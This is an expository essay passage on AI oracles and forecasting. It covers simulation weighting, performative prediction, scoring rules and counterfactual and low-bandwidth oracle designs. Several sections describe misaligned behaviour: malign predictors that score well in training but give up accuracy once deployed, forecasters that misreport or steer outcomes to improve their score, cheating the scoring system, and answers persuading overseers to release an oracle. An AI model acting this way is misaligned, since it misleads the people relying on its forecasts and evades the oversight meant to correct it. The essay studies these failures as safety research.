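Matolcsi expects the real stake to be far larger than that, because whoever prevails in the real world could run millions of simulations on the planets they win. Finnveden makes a similar assumption but notes that the number of simulations might outweigh it. He cites *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism*, a Center on Long-Term Risk paper. It argues that the possibility of being simulated makes short-term help more important relative to the far future, but leaves open which of the two matters more.

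Somebody also has to judge how much more is at stake on the real Earth than on a simulated one, and evidence alone cannot settle that. A person who cares about the total welfare of everyone who will ever live may put the ratio at a billion. Another person may care only about those who live through the next ten years, and may think that people on a simulated Earth count as much as anyone else, which makes the ratio 1. These two people could agree on every fact and still want very different numbers from the oracle.

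The same thing happens in the Sleeping Beauty puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she reports a probability *p* that the coin landed heads. If the Brier loss applies at every waking, her expected total loss is ½(1 − *p*)² + ½ × 2*p*², which is lowest when *p* is one third. If it applies once per experiment, the best report is one half. In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) set the probabilities aside and showed that the correct decision depends on whether the agents involved are selfish or altruistic towards each other.

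*Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) uses chocolate instead of a score. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses between getting a piece if the coin landed heads and getting a piece if a random number falls below *p*. She is indifferent between the offers when *p* is one third if eating two identical pieces and forgetting both is exactly twice as good as eating one. If the second piece adds nothing, she is indifferent when *p* is about 0.382. Her "probability" of heads therefore depends on how much she values repeated experiences.

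In a follow-up, *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi accepts that the weight given to each world is a personal value judgement. He worries that he can adjust the weights until a problem comes out the way he wanted. That may be tolerable for somebody thinking through their own choices. It would be worse in an oracle that advises a government, because 0.89 looks like a finding about the war even though it partly reflects a view about whose lives count.

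It seems better for the oracle to report 0.9 for the actual world and let people decide how much they care about simulations. Ignoring simulations is a value judgement too, but users can see it and correct for it. Similarly, when Matolcsi gives a chance of rain, he means the odds at which he would bet assuming he isn't in a simulation.

### The same loss on every training example

Suppose developers score predictions against the actual world and train on 10,000 recorded questions about weather, harvests and elections. As with the camera and the diamond, a system that learned to predict its own next input would get the same loss on all 10,000 as one that learned to predict the actual world, because simulators wouldn't change the answers to such everyday questions.

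By Bayes' rule, the odds that the system learned one target rather than the other equal the prior odds multiplied by how much better the first target explains the data. Both targets explain this record equally well, so that factor is 1, and another million questions of the same kind would not change the odds. The odds therefore depend on which kind of system the training process tends to find, and nobody has measured that.

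Testing on held-out questions has the same problem. Finnveden points out that the agents inside a malign hypothesis can deliberately predict well on both training and validation data, and give up accuracy only once the system is in use. He sees little difference between this and the more familiar worry that a network with its own goals might behave well until deployment. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes other ways oracles can differ, including whether they are myopic.

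Developers could try to separate the two systems by adding momentous questions, for example about past crises whose records they had held back. If a crisis ended well, a system that expected interference and reported 0.09 would have a loss of 0.83, against 0.01 for one that reported 0.9. Training would strongly penalize the bad forecast. But the system could adapt by concluding that simulators leave old crises alone, and keep predicting its own inputs. That conclusion would be sensible, since a simulator who wants to influence real decisions gains little from questions about past ones.

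Users are another source of training pressure. A commenter on Matolcsi's post argued that if a system took simulation arguments seriously, anyone could manipulate it by promising it rewards outside the simulation, so companies would train this weakness out of their language models long before those models became superhuman. This is a fair reason to expect some resistance to users' claims, but a weaker reason to expect resistance when a system reaches the same conclusion by itself and no user has mentioned simulations.

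### Giving simulated worlds no weight

A more direct proposal is to change the oracle's prior. Designers would describe two worlds to the oracle, both consistent with everything it has observed. In one, it sits in an ordinary galaxy that follows the laws of physics, and in the other, a distant AI generates its inputs. They would then have it assign a prior probability of zero to worlds like the second. Because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, no observation could raise that probability above zero.

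Giving simulations zero weight is stricter than the example requires, since leaving them 1% of the weight already gives 0.891. Zero weight also prevents the oracle from ever learning that it was wrong, even if simulators began to interfere openly. And it would not exclude a simulator powerful enough to reproduce the whole reachable universe, because that simulation would look like the ordinary galaxy from the inside.

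Even in an explicitly Bayesian system, somebody has to find the hypotheses to remove, because the programs in Solomonoff induction are not labelled by whether they contain simulators. A cruder method is to ban programs that run for too long, which would exclude most simulated civilisations. In the discussion under Wyeth's post, one commenter favoured a limit on both length and running time. Another replied that a time limit would usually exclude our own universe too, since running it takes an enormous amount of computation. The predictor would then have to rely on some program that needed less computation and happened to fit the data, and that program might have aims of its own.

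A neural network trained in the ordinary way has no list of hypotheses to edit, because its prior is implicit in its architecture, starting parameters and the way training adjusts them. Designers can instead add an instruction to the question, telling the system to behave as if it were the oracle in this particular box, whether or not it is. But a simulator can copy that instruction into the simulated input and still reward whatever answer it prefers, so a system that predicts its next input would have no reason to change its answer. A system that tries to answer the question its users meant would follow the instruction, but it already has the objective the instruction was supposed to give it.

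Designers may have more room to change how the oracle treats the question as evidence. Suppose that only 1% of the places where the oracle might be running are simulated, that half of all simulated inputs concern a momentous decision, and that only one real input in 10,000 does. When the oracle receives a question about such a decision, it should raise its probability of being in a simulation from 1% to about 98%, which lowers its forecast for war to about 0.02. If it instead treated the question as its designers' choice, carrying no information about where it is running, the probability would stay at 1% and the forecast at 0.891.

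Finnveden draws this distinction for a different purpose. When a person labels images, one can hold the world fixed and ask what label that person would have given to another image. In causal notation, this is *p*(*y* | do(*x*)), the probability of output *y* if somebody sets the input to *x*. A language model instead learns *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability of *y* given that *x* was observed, because the text is its main evidence about who is writing and in what circumstances. Designers of a predictor with an explicit world model could choose the *do* version for their questions, but a language model would lose much of its ability if it stopped drawing conclusions from its input.

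Even if the repair worked perfectly, a system scored on the actual world would still have an incentive to change that world to lower its loss. The commenter who proposed the repair also warned that pure oracles would make cynical, self-fulfilling prophecies. Bengio and colleagues say it is natural to worry that a capable system trained to reduce prediction error might learn to influence what it predicts.

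## When publishing a forecast changes the outcome

A predictor can influence what it predicts when people react to its forecasts. For example, a crowdfunding site might publish the chance that each campaign will reach its target. Backers like to pledge to campaigns that look likely to succeed, so a higher forecast attracts more pledges and makes success more likely. This effect is called *performative prediction*. The name comes from a 2020 machine-learning paper by Perdomo and colleagues, but economists were working on the problem in the 1950s.

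Let *f*(*p*) be the chance of success once the site has published the forecast *p*. For a campaign, *f*(*p*) varies with *p*, unlike in the earlier rain example, where it was always 0.7. A *fixed point* is a forecast for which *f*(*p*) = *p*, so it is still correct after people react to it. An honest forecaster who knows *f* has to publish a fixed point, because any other forecast would be wrong once published.

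### Whether a correct forecast exists

The sociologist Robert Merton described self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948, using the example of a bank run. His work raised the worry that nobody could publish a correct prediction about people, because people would react to it. In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani argued that a correct public prediction can exist despite the reaction. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election polls that year. Both proofs use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology.

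For a single probability, the proof uses the difference *f*(*p*) − *p*. This difference is at least 0 when *p* is 0 and at most 0 when *p* is 1, because *f*(*p*) is itself a probability. If *f* has no jumps, the difference must be zero for some *p* from 0 to 1, and that *p* is a fixed point.

There may be no correct forecast if a small change in the published forecast can make the probability of the outcome jump. Suppose a regulator steps in whenever the published chance of a bank failure reaches 50%, and that stepping in cuts the actual chance from 80% to 10%. Any forecast below 50% is then too low, and any forecast of 50% or more is too high. If the regulator instead became gradually more likely to step in as the forecast rose, there would be a correct forecast.

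Finding the fixed point is harder than proving that it exists. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know the whole of *f*, including how far people will believe the forecast, because each level of belief has a different correct forecast. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) finds, in a model of exchange under uncertainty, that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the prediction relies on a very narrow class of data.

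In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether an AI system would have a reason to publish the correct forecast, a question the earlier work had not addressed. They found that, under a proper scoring rule, it usually would not.

### The best-scoring forecast of a campaign

Suppose a campaign has a 30% chance if the site publishes a forecast of 0%, and each ten-point increase in the forecast raises that chance by five points. Then *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*. The only fixed point, where *f*(*p*) = *p*, is 0.6.

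If the event has probability *q*, the expected Brier loss of reporting *p* is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to *q* − 2*pq* + *p*². Substituting 0.3 + 0.5*p* for *q* cancels the squared terms and leaves 0.3 − 0.1*p*. This loss is lowest at *p* = 1, so the best-scoring report is that the campaign will certainly succeed.

| Published forecast | Chance of success afterwards | Expected Brier loss | Expected logarithmic loss |
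|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.778 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.714 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.673 |
| 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.218 | 0.638 |
| 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.655 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | infinite |

As in the rain example, the expected Brier loss is *q*(1 − *q*), from the unpredictability of the event, plus (*p* − *q*)², from the error in the forecast. The honest forecast of 0.6 has no error, so its loss is the 0.24 from unpredictability. Reporting 1 raises the chance of success to 0.8, which lowers the loss from unpredictability to 0.16 but adds 0.04 from error. The total falls to 0.20, so the forecaster scores better with a less accurate forecast because it makes the event more predictable.

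The logarithmic loss rules out a report of 1, because the loss is infinite if a forecaster reports certainty and turns out wrong. It still doesn't favour honesty. The report that minimises the expected loss satisfies *p* − 0.6 = *p*(1 − *p*) ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), whose solution is about 0.82. The campaign's chance of success is then about 0.71, so the forecast is 11 percentage points too high.

The distortion shrinks when the forecast has less influence. If *f*(*p*) were 0.48 + 0.2*p*, the fixed point would still be 0.6, but the report with the lowest Brier loss would be 0.633, which would make the true chance about 0.607.

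### How far a different scoring rule can help

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper scoring rule avoids this problem. For any such rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, they construct a response function whose only fixed point is that probability, but for which some dishonest report scores better.

The proof starts from an extreme case in which every forecast comes true, so *f*(*p*) = *p*. Every report is then honest, but some score better than others. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, while reporting 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.09. If the forecaster's influence is slightly weaker, so that *f*(*p*) = 0.9*p* + 0.06, only 0.6 is honest, since a report of 0.9 produces a chance of 0.87. But reporting 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.114, less than half the loss for reporting 0.6. The same construction works for every strictly proper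 rule, because each gives some other honest forecast in the extreme case a better expected score than the one chosen to remain honest.

They also show that such cases are typical. If one draws a smooth response function at random, under fairly mild conditions, the probability is zero that an honest forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is the best-scoring one. The Brier score shows why. Differentiating its expected loss gives

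2(*p* − *f*(*p*)) + *f*′(*p*)(1 − 2*p*),

where *f*′(*p*) is the slope of the response, or how fast the chance changes as the forecast rises. At an honest forecast the left-hand term is zero. The forecast can then be optimal only if the other term is zero too, which requires either that small changes in the forecast have no effect or that *p* is exactly one half.

The same formula gives a limit on the error. Under the Brier score, the best-scoring report differs from the true chance by at most *L*/2, where *L* is the steepest slope of the response function. Under the logarithmic score, the limit is about 0.22*L*. In the crowdfunding example, *L* is 0.5, so the limits are 0.25 and 0.11, and the actual errors are 0.20 and 0.11. A developer who knows that a system's forecasts have little influence can therefore expect only small distortions, but it would be difficult to establish that a widely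 read system has so little influence.

For events with two outcomes, developers can make the error as small as they like by using an exponential scoring rule. Under such a rule, an honest forecast of *p* has an expected score proportional to e^(*Kp*), where the developers choose *K*. The error cannot exceed *L*/*K*. With *K* = 50, the best-scoring report for the crowdfunding campaign is 0.62 and the true chance is 0.61.

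This accuracy comes with uneven penalties for error. With *K* = 50, an error of a given size is penalized over 4,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. A system trained on that score might learn to predict well near two thirds and badly near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with a comparable guarantee has this kind of imbalance, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response function of a given steepness.

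They also ran simulations with five outcomes and 948 random linear response functions, using the quadratic score (equivalent to the Brier score). The straight-line distance between the reported and true probabilities averaged 0.10 and exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of cases. These simulations are highly simplified, and nobody has measured the response functions of real forecasts in this way, so the figures only suggest that the effect need not be tiny. The theorems also assume a forecaster that knows its influence and maximises its score, and they don't establish whether real training produces one.

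### Several honest forecasts

An honest forecaster can still do damage if more than one forecast would come true. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Depositors read the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money, and the chance of a run becomes

*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. If the newspaper publishes 10%, the chance of a run will be 10%, and if it publishes 90%, the chance will be 90%. Depositors and the bank would much prefer the lower forecast, but the Brier loss is 0.09 for either, so the score gives the system no reason to choose it. If the system may also report dishonestly, the best-scoring forecast is 100%. Publishing that forecast makes the chance of a run about 95% and lowers the expected loss to 0.054.

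Palacio-Vera's model helps explain why bank runs work this way. He calls people who do what they expect others to do "trackers", and depositors are the standard case. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even when nobody could have made a correct forecast in private. People then learn very little about the bank from the forecast, because a different forecast would have been just as accurate.

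Under a proper scoring rule, a fixed point that lies between two others never has the best expected score, because the expected score for honest reports is a strictly convex function of the probability. The Brier score treats both outcomes alike, so it favours whichever honest forecast is further from one half. Other proper rules favour one outcome. For example, the exponential rule with a large *K* would prevent any large misreport about the bank, but it would favour the forecast close to 0.9 and so bring about the run.

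A small change to the scoring rule can reverse the forecaster's incentive to influence the outcome. Suppose the crowdfunding site's developers add 0.4 to the Brier loss whenever a campaign succeeds. The rule is still strictly proper, because the change adds the same expected loss to every report by a forecaster with no influence. But with *f*(*p*) = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, the total expected loss is now 0.42 + 0.1*p*, so the best report is 0, which leaves the campaign with a 30% chance of success. The two versions of the score give a weather forecaster the same incentives, but the added term gives the crowdfunding forecaster an incentive to lower a campaign's chance of success instead of raising it.

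Publishing a forecast can do three kinds of harm, which can occur separately. A forecaster that reports 1 when the chance is 0.8 misleads the people who rely on the number. If it also raised the chance from 0.6 to 0.8, it made the world more predictable, which would be a harm even if it had then reported 0.8 truthfully. In the bank example, the system can cause harm by choosing the forecast that leads to a run, even if it reports accurately. A scoring rule that guarantees accuracy addresses only misreporting.

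Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) made these problems familiar to AI safety researchers. In the story, a forecasting system set up to maximise accuracy interferes with the world in ways nobody intended. People buy shares and vote based on its answers, and it has an incentive to make the world easier to predict.

*Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* collects cases such as the introduction of surnames, which made populations easier for officials to identify, count and tax. A commenter described a shop that orders exactly as much stock as it expects to sell. If 200 customers want a product and the shop forecasts 100 sales, it stocks 100, sells 100, and the forecast looks perfect. Any forecast from 0 to 200 would have come true, so the shop cannot tell from its forecasting accuracy that it is losing half its customers. These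 examples show that a prediction can be accurate without being useful, but people made the decisions in both cases, and neither is evidence that an AI system learned to steer outcomes.

### Treating the outcome as given

Developers can change what the predictor optimises instead of looking for a better scoring rule. A predictor that maximises its expected score, counting its own influence, evaluates each forecast in the world that forecast would create. It could instead treat the chance of the event, *q*, as fixed and only try to match its forecast, *p*, to it. The derivative of the Brier score is then 2(*p* − *q*), without the term that rewarded influence.

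A forecast *p* is *performatively stable* if it has the best expected score when the event's chance is *f*(*p*), the chance that results from publishing *p*. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast is always the event's actual chance, so *p* is stable exactly when it is a fixed point, meaning *f*(*p*) = *p*.

A forecaster can reach a fixed point by repeatedly correcting its forecast. Suppose the crowdfunding site first publishes 0.3, and 45% of such campaigns succeed. It publishes 0.45 for the next batch, 52.5% succeed, and it then publishes 0.525. Each round halves the distance to 0.6. Repeated gradient descent, which moves the forecast part of the way towards the observed outcomes each time, also converges to fixed points under suitable conditions. Oesterheld and colleagues find that prediction markets similarly settle close to a fixed point if each trader has little weight.

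In the bank example, the final forecast depends on the first one. A newspaper that first publishes 0.5 moves to 0.476 and continues down to 0.1, while one that first publishes 0.7 moves to 0.718 and continues up to 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues consider such a system safer because it reports honestly and does not select the fixed point to serve any goal. That seems right, but an arbitrary starting forecast can also cause a bank run.

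A predictor can also make self-fulfilling forecasts without representing itself, so keeping it ignorant of itself is not enough to prevent them. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, John Maxwell describes operators who ask the same question repeatedly, each time telling the system how people reacted to its last answer. The answers change until one stays the same, and that answer is a fixed point. Two predictors with no self-knowledge could reach a fixed point together if each received the other's forecasts as data. Maxwell adds that a predictor that believes another, highly accurate forecaster exists may revise its picture of the future until that forecaster's predictions come true in it.

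### How bad an honest forecast can be

Even a unique fixed point may be far from what would have happened without a forecast. Armstrong (2019), in *Predicting perverse donors*, imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 and asks the recipient to predict the donation. Whatever the recipient predicts, the donor writes a new cheque for £1 less, down to a minimum of £0. The only accurate prediction is £0, so a recipient who predicts accurately gets nothing. If the donor instead adds £1 to the prediction, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

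Neither the original cheque nor the size of the adjustment affects either answer, so a donor who subtracted only a penny would produce the same result. If the donor could also fine the recipient, the accurate prediction would be the largest possible fine. This is what Armstrong means when he argues that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. The feedback between prediction and response determines both, and the facts that people wanted to know about may have no influence.

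Accepting rough predictions doesn't fix this. If being within £1 counts as correct, every prediction from £0 to £2,000,000 is correct, and the original cheque still doesn't affect which one the predictor gives.

Probabilities can behave similarly when a forecast strongly influences the outcome. If *f*(*p*) = *a* + 0.95*p*, the fixed point is *a* ÷ 0.05, so raising *a* from 0.01 to 0.04 moves it from 0.2 to 0.8. A change of three percentage points in the background facts therefore changes the honest forecast by sixty, and an equally small error about how people respond would have the same effect.

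Armstrong admits that the donor is far-fetched and that most real decisions are not so sensitive. He is more worried about predictions that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year asks an AI to forecast next year's profit, and the forecast is zero. The owner may conclude that a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the forecast correct. If the forecast is £10 million, the owner may look for the one risky project that could earn that much, fund it and cancel everything else.

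In his most exotic example, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits, grouped as 19-21-16-5-18-9-14-20, encode the letters "SUPERINT". The owner takes this as advice to build a superintelligence, which then delivers exactly that profit. The AI could make this prediction without wanting a superintelligence, as long as its model was good enough to find that the number would come true if predicted.

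A simple predictor without a good model of the world is unlikely to find such answers. Armstrong fears that a system could get there gradually, by learning that some ordinary forecasts are more self-fulfilling than others and becoming skilled at influencing its readers. The zero-profit forecast seems the more realistic danger, because it requires only an owner who trusts the system more than the company's accounts.

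### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

Some forecasts make the predicted event less likely. A doctor who sees a high predicted risk of a heart attack may prescribe drugs that lower the risk. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, calls such predictions self-negating. He opens the paper with the biblical prophet Jonah, who predicted that Nineveh would be destroyed. Its people repented, and the city survived.

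In one of his examples, a teacher warns a student about failing an exam, so the student studies and passes. Suppose the student has a 50% chance of failing without a warning, and each ten points of forecast risk lower that chance by five points, so *f*(*p*) = 0.5 − 0.5*p*. If the teacher publishes the original 50%, only 25% of such students will fail. The forecasts will look inaccurate, although the warnings prevented half the failures.

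The honest forecast is one third, but the teacher gets a better expected Brier score by reporting 0.375, which lowers the chance of failing to about 0.31. A stronger warning makes failure rarer and therefore easier to predict, so the teacher gains by overstating the risk. This helps the student, and many people would forgive it. If the forecast affected the outcome differently, the same incentive could lead a forecaster to understate a danger.

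Self-negating forecasts also make it harder to judge a forecaster. Levmore worries that audiences will lose trust in people whose warnings worked, and that even excellent forecasters will therefore depart from predictions they know to be good. The collection of Predict-O-Matic cases includes a pessimistic forecast from the West African Ebola epidemic that may have helped contain it early. Simply comparing that forecast with the outcome would count it as an error.

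In financial markets, a forecast may come true at first and then fail. Levmore imagines that the investor Warren Buffett announces he is avoiding private equity firms, which invest in companies without publicly traded shares, because they are overvalued. Other investors follow him and withdraw their money, and the value of these firms falls as he predicted. But the firms now have less to spend, so they buy only the most promising companies, and their returns rise. People may then conclude that Buffett was wrong about the industry, even though his prediction helped improve it.

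This argument depends on the firms being able to rank the companies they might buy, and Levmore acknowledges that it is hard to test because so many other things affect returns. He also expects the effect to disappear once market participants have learned from repeated episodes. Rarer predictions, such as warnings of disaster, give people fewer chances to learn.

Palacio-Vera's model makes a similar distinction between single forecasts and repeated ones. He calls drivers choosing between two equally good roads "hermits" because they avoid the road they expect others to take. Suppose they expect 80% of traffic on road A, so only 20% of them use it. If everyone then expects 20%, 80% will use it the next day, and the traffic will swing back and forth indefinitely. If they instead correct only a quarter of their error each day, their expectation goes from 80% to 65%, then to 57.5%, and settles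 at 50%. Palacio-Vera shows that in this case a correct public forecast eventually succeeds even if people don't fully believe it at first.

Where people cannot learn in this way, a forecaster's record is hard to interpret, because successful warnings can make it look worse and influence over outcomes can make it look better. Levmore proposes testing would-be oracles on secret predictions, so that nobody can respond before the outcome is known.

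## Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Levmore proposed secret predictions as a way to test forecasters. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already suggested using them to train one. Their *counterfactual oracle* earns a score only for answers that nobody reads, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. On the crowdfunding site, each forecast would go through these steps:

1. The site asks how likely a campaign is to reach its target, and the oracle stores its answer where nobody can see it.
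2. A random draw selects the answer for *erasure* with a small probability, such as 1 in 10.
3. If the draw does not select the answer, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read what it wrote.
4. If the draw selects the answer, nobody ever reads it. An automated system waits for the campaign to end, compares the stored answer with the result and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

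The reward is

*R* = *I* × *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer, *S* is a proper scoring rule, and *I* is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise.

To see why influence cannot raise this reward, let ε be the probability of erasure and *h* the campaign's chance of success when nobody sees a forecast. If *S* is the Brier loss with its sign reversed, the expected reward for reporting *p* is

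−ε[(*p* − *h*)² + *h*(1 − *h*)] + (1 − ε) × 0.

The effect of publishing the forecast, *f*(*p*), would appear in the second term, but the reward there is always zero. The first term depends on *h*, which an unread forecast cannot change, so the best report is *p* = *h*.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) reaches the same result with causal diagrams. The oracle's reward depends on the outcome only when nobody reads its answer, and an unread answer cannot affect the outcome. An answer that people read can change the world but not the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to use it to steer events.

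The proof assumes that the oracle cannot affect the draw. Under a Brier-type score every reward is zero or negative, so an oracle that could make erasures rarer would gain by doing so. The proof also assumes that an erased answer has no effect on the outcome, which is false in most of the known failures.

### The cost in accuracy

In the earlier example, publishing a forecast of 50% gave a campaign a 55% chance of success. Suppose its chance is 50% if the site publishes nothing. The counterfactual oracle then reports 50%, which is five percentage points too low once people have read it. This is still more accurate than the report of 100% that the ordinary Brier score favoured, which was 20 points too high. But an honest forecaster that accounted for its effect on readers would have published the fixed point, 60%, which would have matched the campaign's chance of success.

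More training does not remove this error. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. With no published forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. When a forecast was published, each company made 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6. The network's squared error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. By their formula, an oracle with no error on erased forecasts would still have an average squared error of about 19 on published ones.

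How much this matters depends on how strongly people react to the prediction. Armstrong's perverse donor, who always gives £1 less than the prediction, is an easy case. A counterfactual oracle would predict the £1,000,000 on the original cheque and be wrong by only £1.

When people want a warning, they may even prefer a prediction of what would happen if nobody read it. For the student facing an exam, the counterfactual oracle would report 50%. That is 25 points too high once the student has read it, but it tells the teacher how much danger the student is in if nobody acts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes the general point that people who ask about future risks want predictions that lead people to prevent the predicted outcome.

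The design is useless for questions about the effects of people reading the answer, such as how many pledges a forecast will attract. It also fails if nobody would do the thing in question without the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors try the treatment after the answer is erased, since otherwise the automated system has no result to score.

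Users can sometimes work around this by committing to what they will do after an erasure. *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, gives the example of a funder choosing among a million research projects. The funder promises that, if the answer stays hidden, it will fund two teams at random and compare them after a year. It then asks the oracle which team would most consistently beat a random rival.

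*Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* reports that the best entries for this design were questions about what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. One entry was to have the oracle predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum. Once people have read the predicted posts, they will probably write different ones, so the prediction will be wrong, but the posts could still be useful.

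Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer describes a situation the people asking are not in, because it assumes they won't read the answer and they know they will. He would still let the answer influence its readers, but would have the oracle report a set of probabilities so that it can't choose among self-fulfilling answers. The set must contain whatever chance would result if readers adopted any part of it, and a fixed rule picks the smallest such set.

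If people react smoothly, and higher forecasts never lower the chance, the smallest interval of this kind runs from the chance when nobody reads the forecast to the fixed point reached by repeatedly correcting the forecast from there. For the campaign, it runs from 0.5 to 0.6. This seems more informative than either number alone, but it can miss possibilities. Heitzig describes a startup whose chance without a forecast is 0.4, and for which forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each come true. The smallest interval contains 0.1 but not 0.8 or 0.9. An interval containing all three forecasts runs from 0.1 to 0.9, which would tell the founder very little.

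### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's *low-bandwidth oracle* lets people read every answer, but the oracle must choose from a list of answers that its developers consider safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of companies on a stock exchange. People act on the answer, and the oracle receives its score at the end of the episode.

The restriction protects against answers that would persuade people to release the oracle or give it more power, because "yes" is too short to contain a persuasive argument. It does not protect against self-fulfilling answers. If the bank's depositors ask whether there will be a run, either permitted answer might come true because they read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend asking questions for which reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best.

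The score must also depend only on the current question, because several harmless answers could add up to a harmful one. Suppose developers are confident that any message of up to 5 bits is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They could ask two oracles for 5 bits each. This is safe if they can check and score the first half before asking for the second. But if they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle could supply half of a message that gets both released.

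Armstrong later compared the designs in a toy simulation. On each turn, a system predicts a number from −5 to 5, and the outcome depends on the published prediction plus random noise. The fixed points are −2 and 4. Without cheating, a system gets its lowest error by predicting −2.5, where there is no noise and the outcome is −3, so the squared error is 0.25. Armstrong also added an artificial point at 2.5 with zero error, to represent cheating the scoring system or tricking the people who run it.

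| Design | Where its predictions settle | Expected squared error when published |
|---|---|---|
| Averages past outcomes, ignoring its influence | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Low-bandwidth, limited to the 11 whole numbers | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in the rest | 1 |
| Unrestricted, with 101 values in steps of 0.1 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, with 1 prediction in 10 erased | 1 | 2 |

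The system that ignored its influence did worse after 10,000 turns than it had early on. The unrestricted system tried every value and found the cheat. The low-bandwidth oracle missed the cheat only because 2.5 was not on its list. It would have found the cheat if Armstrong had put it at 3.

On an erased turn, the simulation published a 0 in place of the counterfactual oracle's prediction. The oracle learned only from these turns, on which it could not cheat by influencing the outcome, and it correctly learned that their average outcome was 1. But publishing a 1 leads to an average outcome of 2, so this oracle's predictions were also wrong when people read them.

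### Erasure as a way of choosing training data

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Dai, 2019) describes the design in standard machine-learning terms. The system learns from questions paired with correct answers and keeps learning while in use, and a random draw decides which live questions become training examples. An erasure means that the draw has picked the current question. People may study that question to work out the correct answer, as long as they cannot see the oracle's answer.

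Dai took the random draw from Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Developers normally collect training examples before deploying a system, so the questions it gets in use may come to differ from those it was trained on. Christiano instead picks training examples at random after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict the draw, it cannot tell training questions from ordinary ones. The outcomes may still differ, because the training outcomes all come from cases in which nobody read the forecast.

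The method is also slow. With an erasure rate of 1 in 10, the crowdfunding site would get 1,000 training examples from 10,000 campaigns, and would have no forecast for those 1,000 campaigns. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the site would lose only ten forecasts, but the oracle would have ten examples to learn from.

Armstrong showed that the oracle does not need rewards either. It can be a plain sequence predictor, which reads a history of observations and forecasts the next one. Operators can add a special symbol to the history whenever they erase a prediction. To get a counterfactual answer, they ask what would follow that symbol, even if they intend to read the answer. For the campaign, the predictor would give 0.5 with the symbol and 0.6 without it, assuming it finds the fixed point. The gap roughly measures how much its forecasts influence people.

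*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a version in which erasures happen only in the imagined world that the system uses for planning, so users could read every real answer. But if the system imagined that world wrongly, there would be no real erased cases to correct it.

### Asking again, and asking somebody else

People whose answer is erased will be tempted to ask again. Suppose the crowdfunding site turns to a second oracle, which also has a 1-in-10 chance of erasure. The second oracle reports 0.5, and publishing that gives the campaign a 0.55 chance. The first oracle's erased answer then scores best at 0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.545. If the site keeps asking until it gets an answer it can read, a published forecast precedes every outcome, and the accurate answer is the fixed point of 0.6. If there are several fixed points, as with the bank, each is again an accurate answer.

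Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* doubts that people would obey, since they could rephrase the question or break it into parts. The oracle could instead assume that all repeat answers will be erased too. But five erasures in a row would happen only once in 100,000 times, and people who had asked five times without an answer might behave very strangely. A commenter on *Contest* suggested a kind of insurance that would compensate users for erased answers, which seems more practical because erasures are rare.

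Other people's oracles cause the same problem even if nobody asks twice. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a case in which OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts prices as if its own answer will stay hidden but people will read the other's. The only stable answer for both is then a fixed point.

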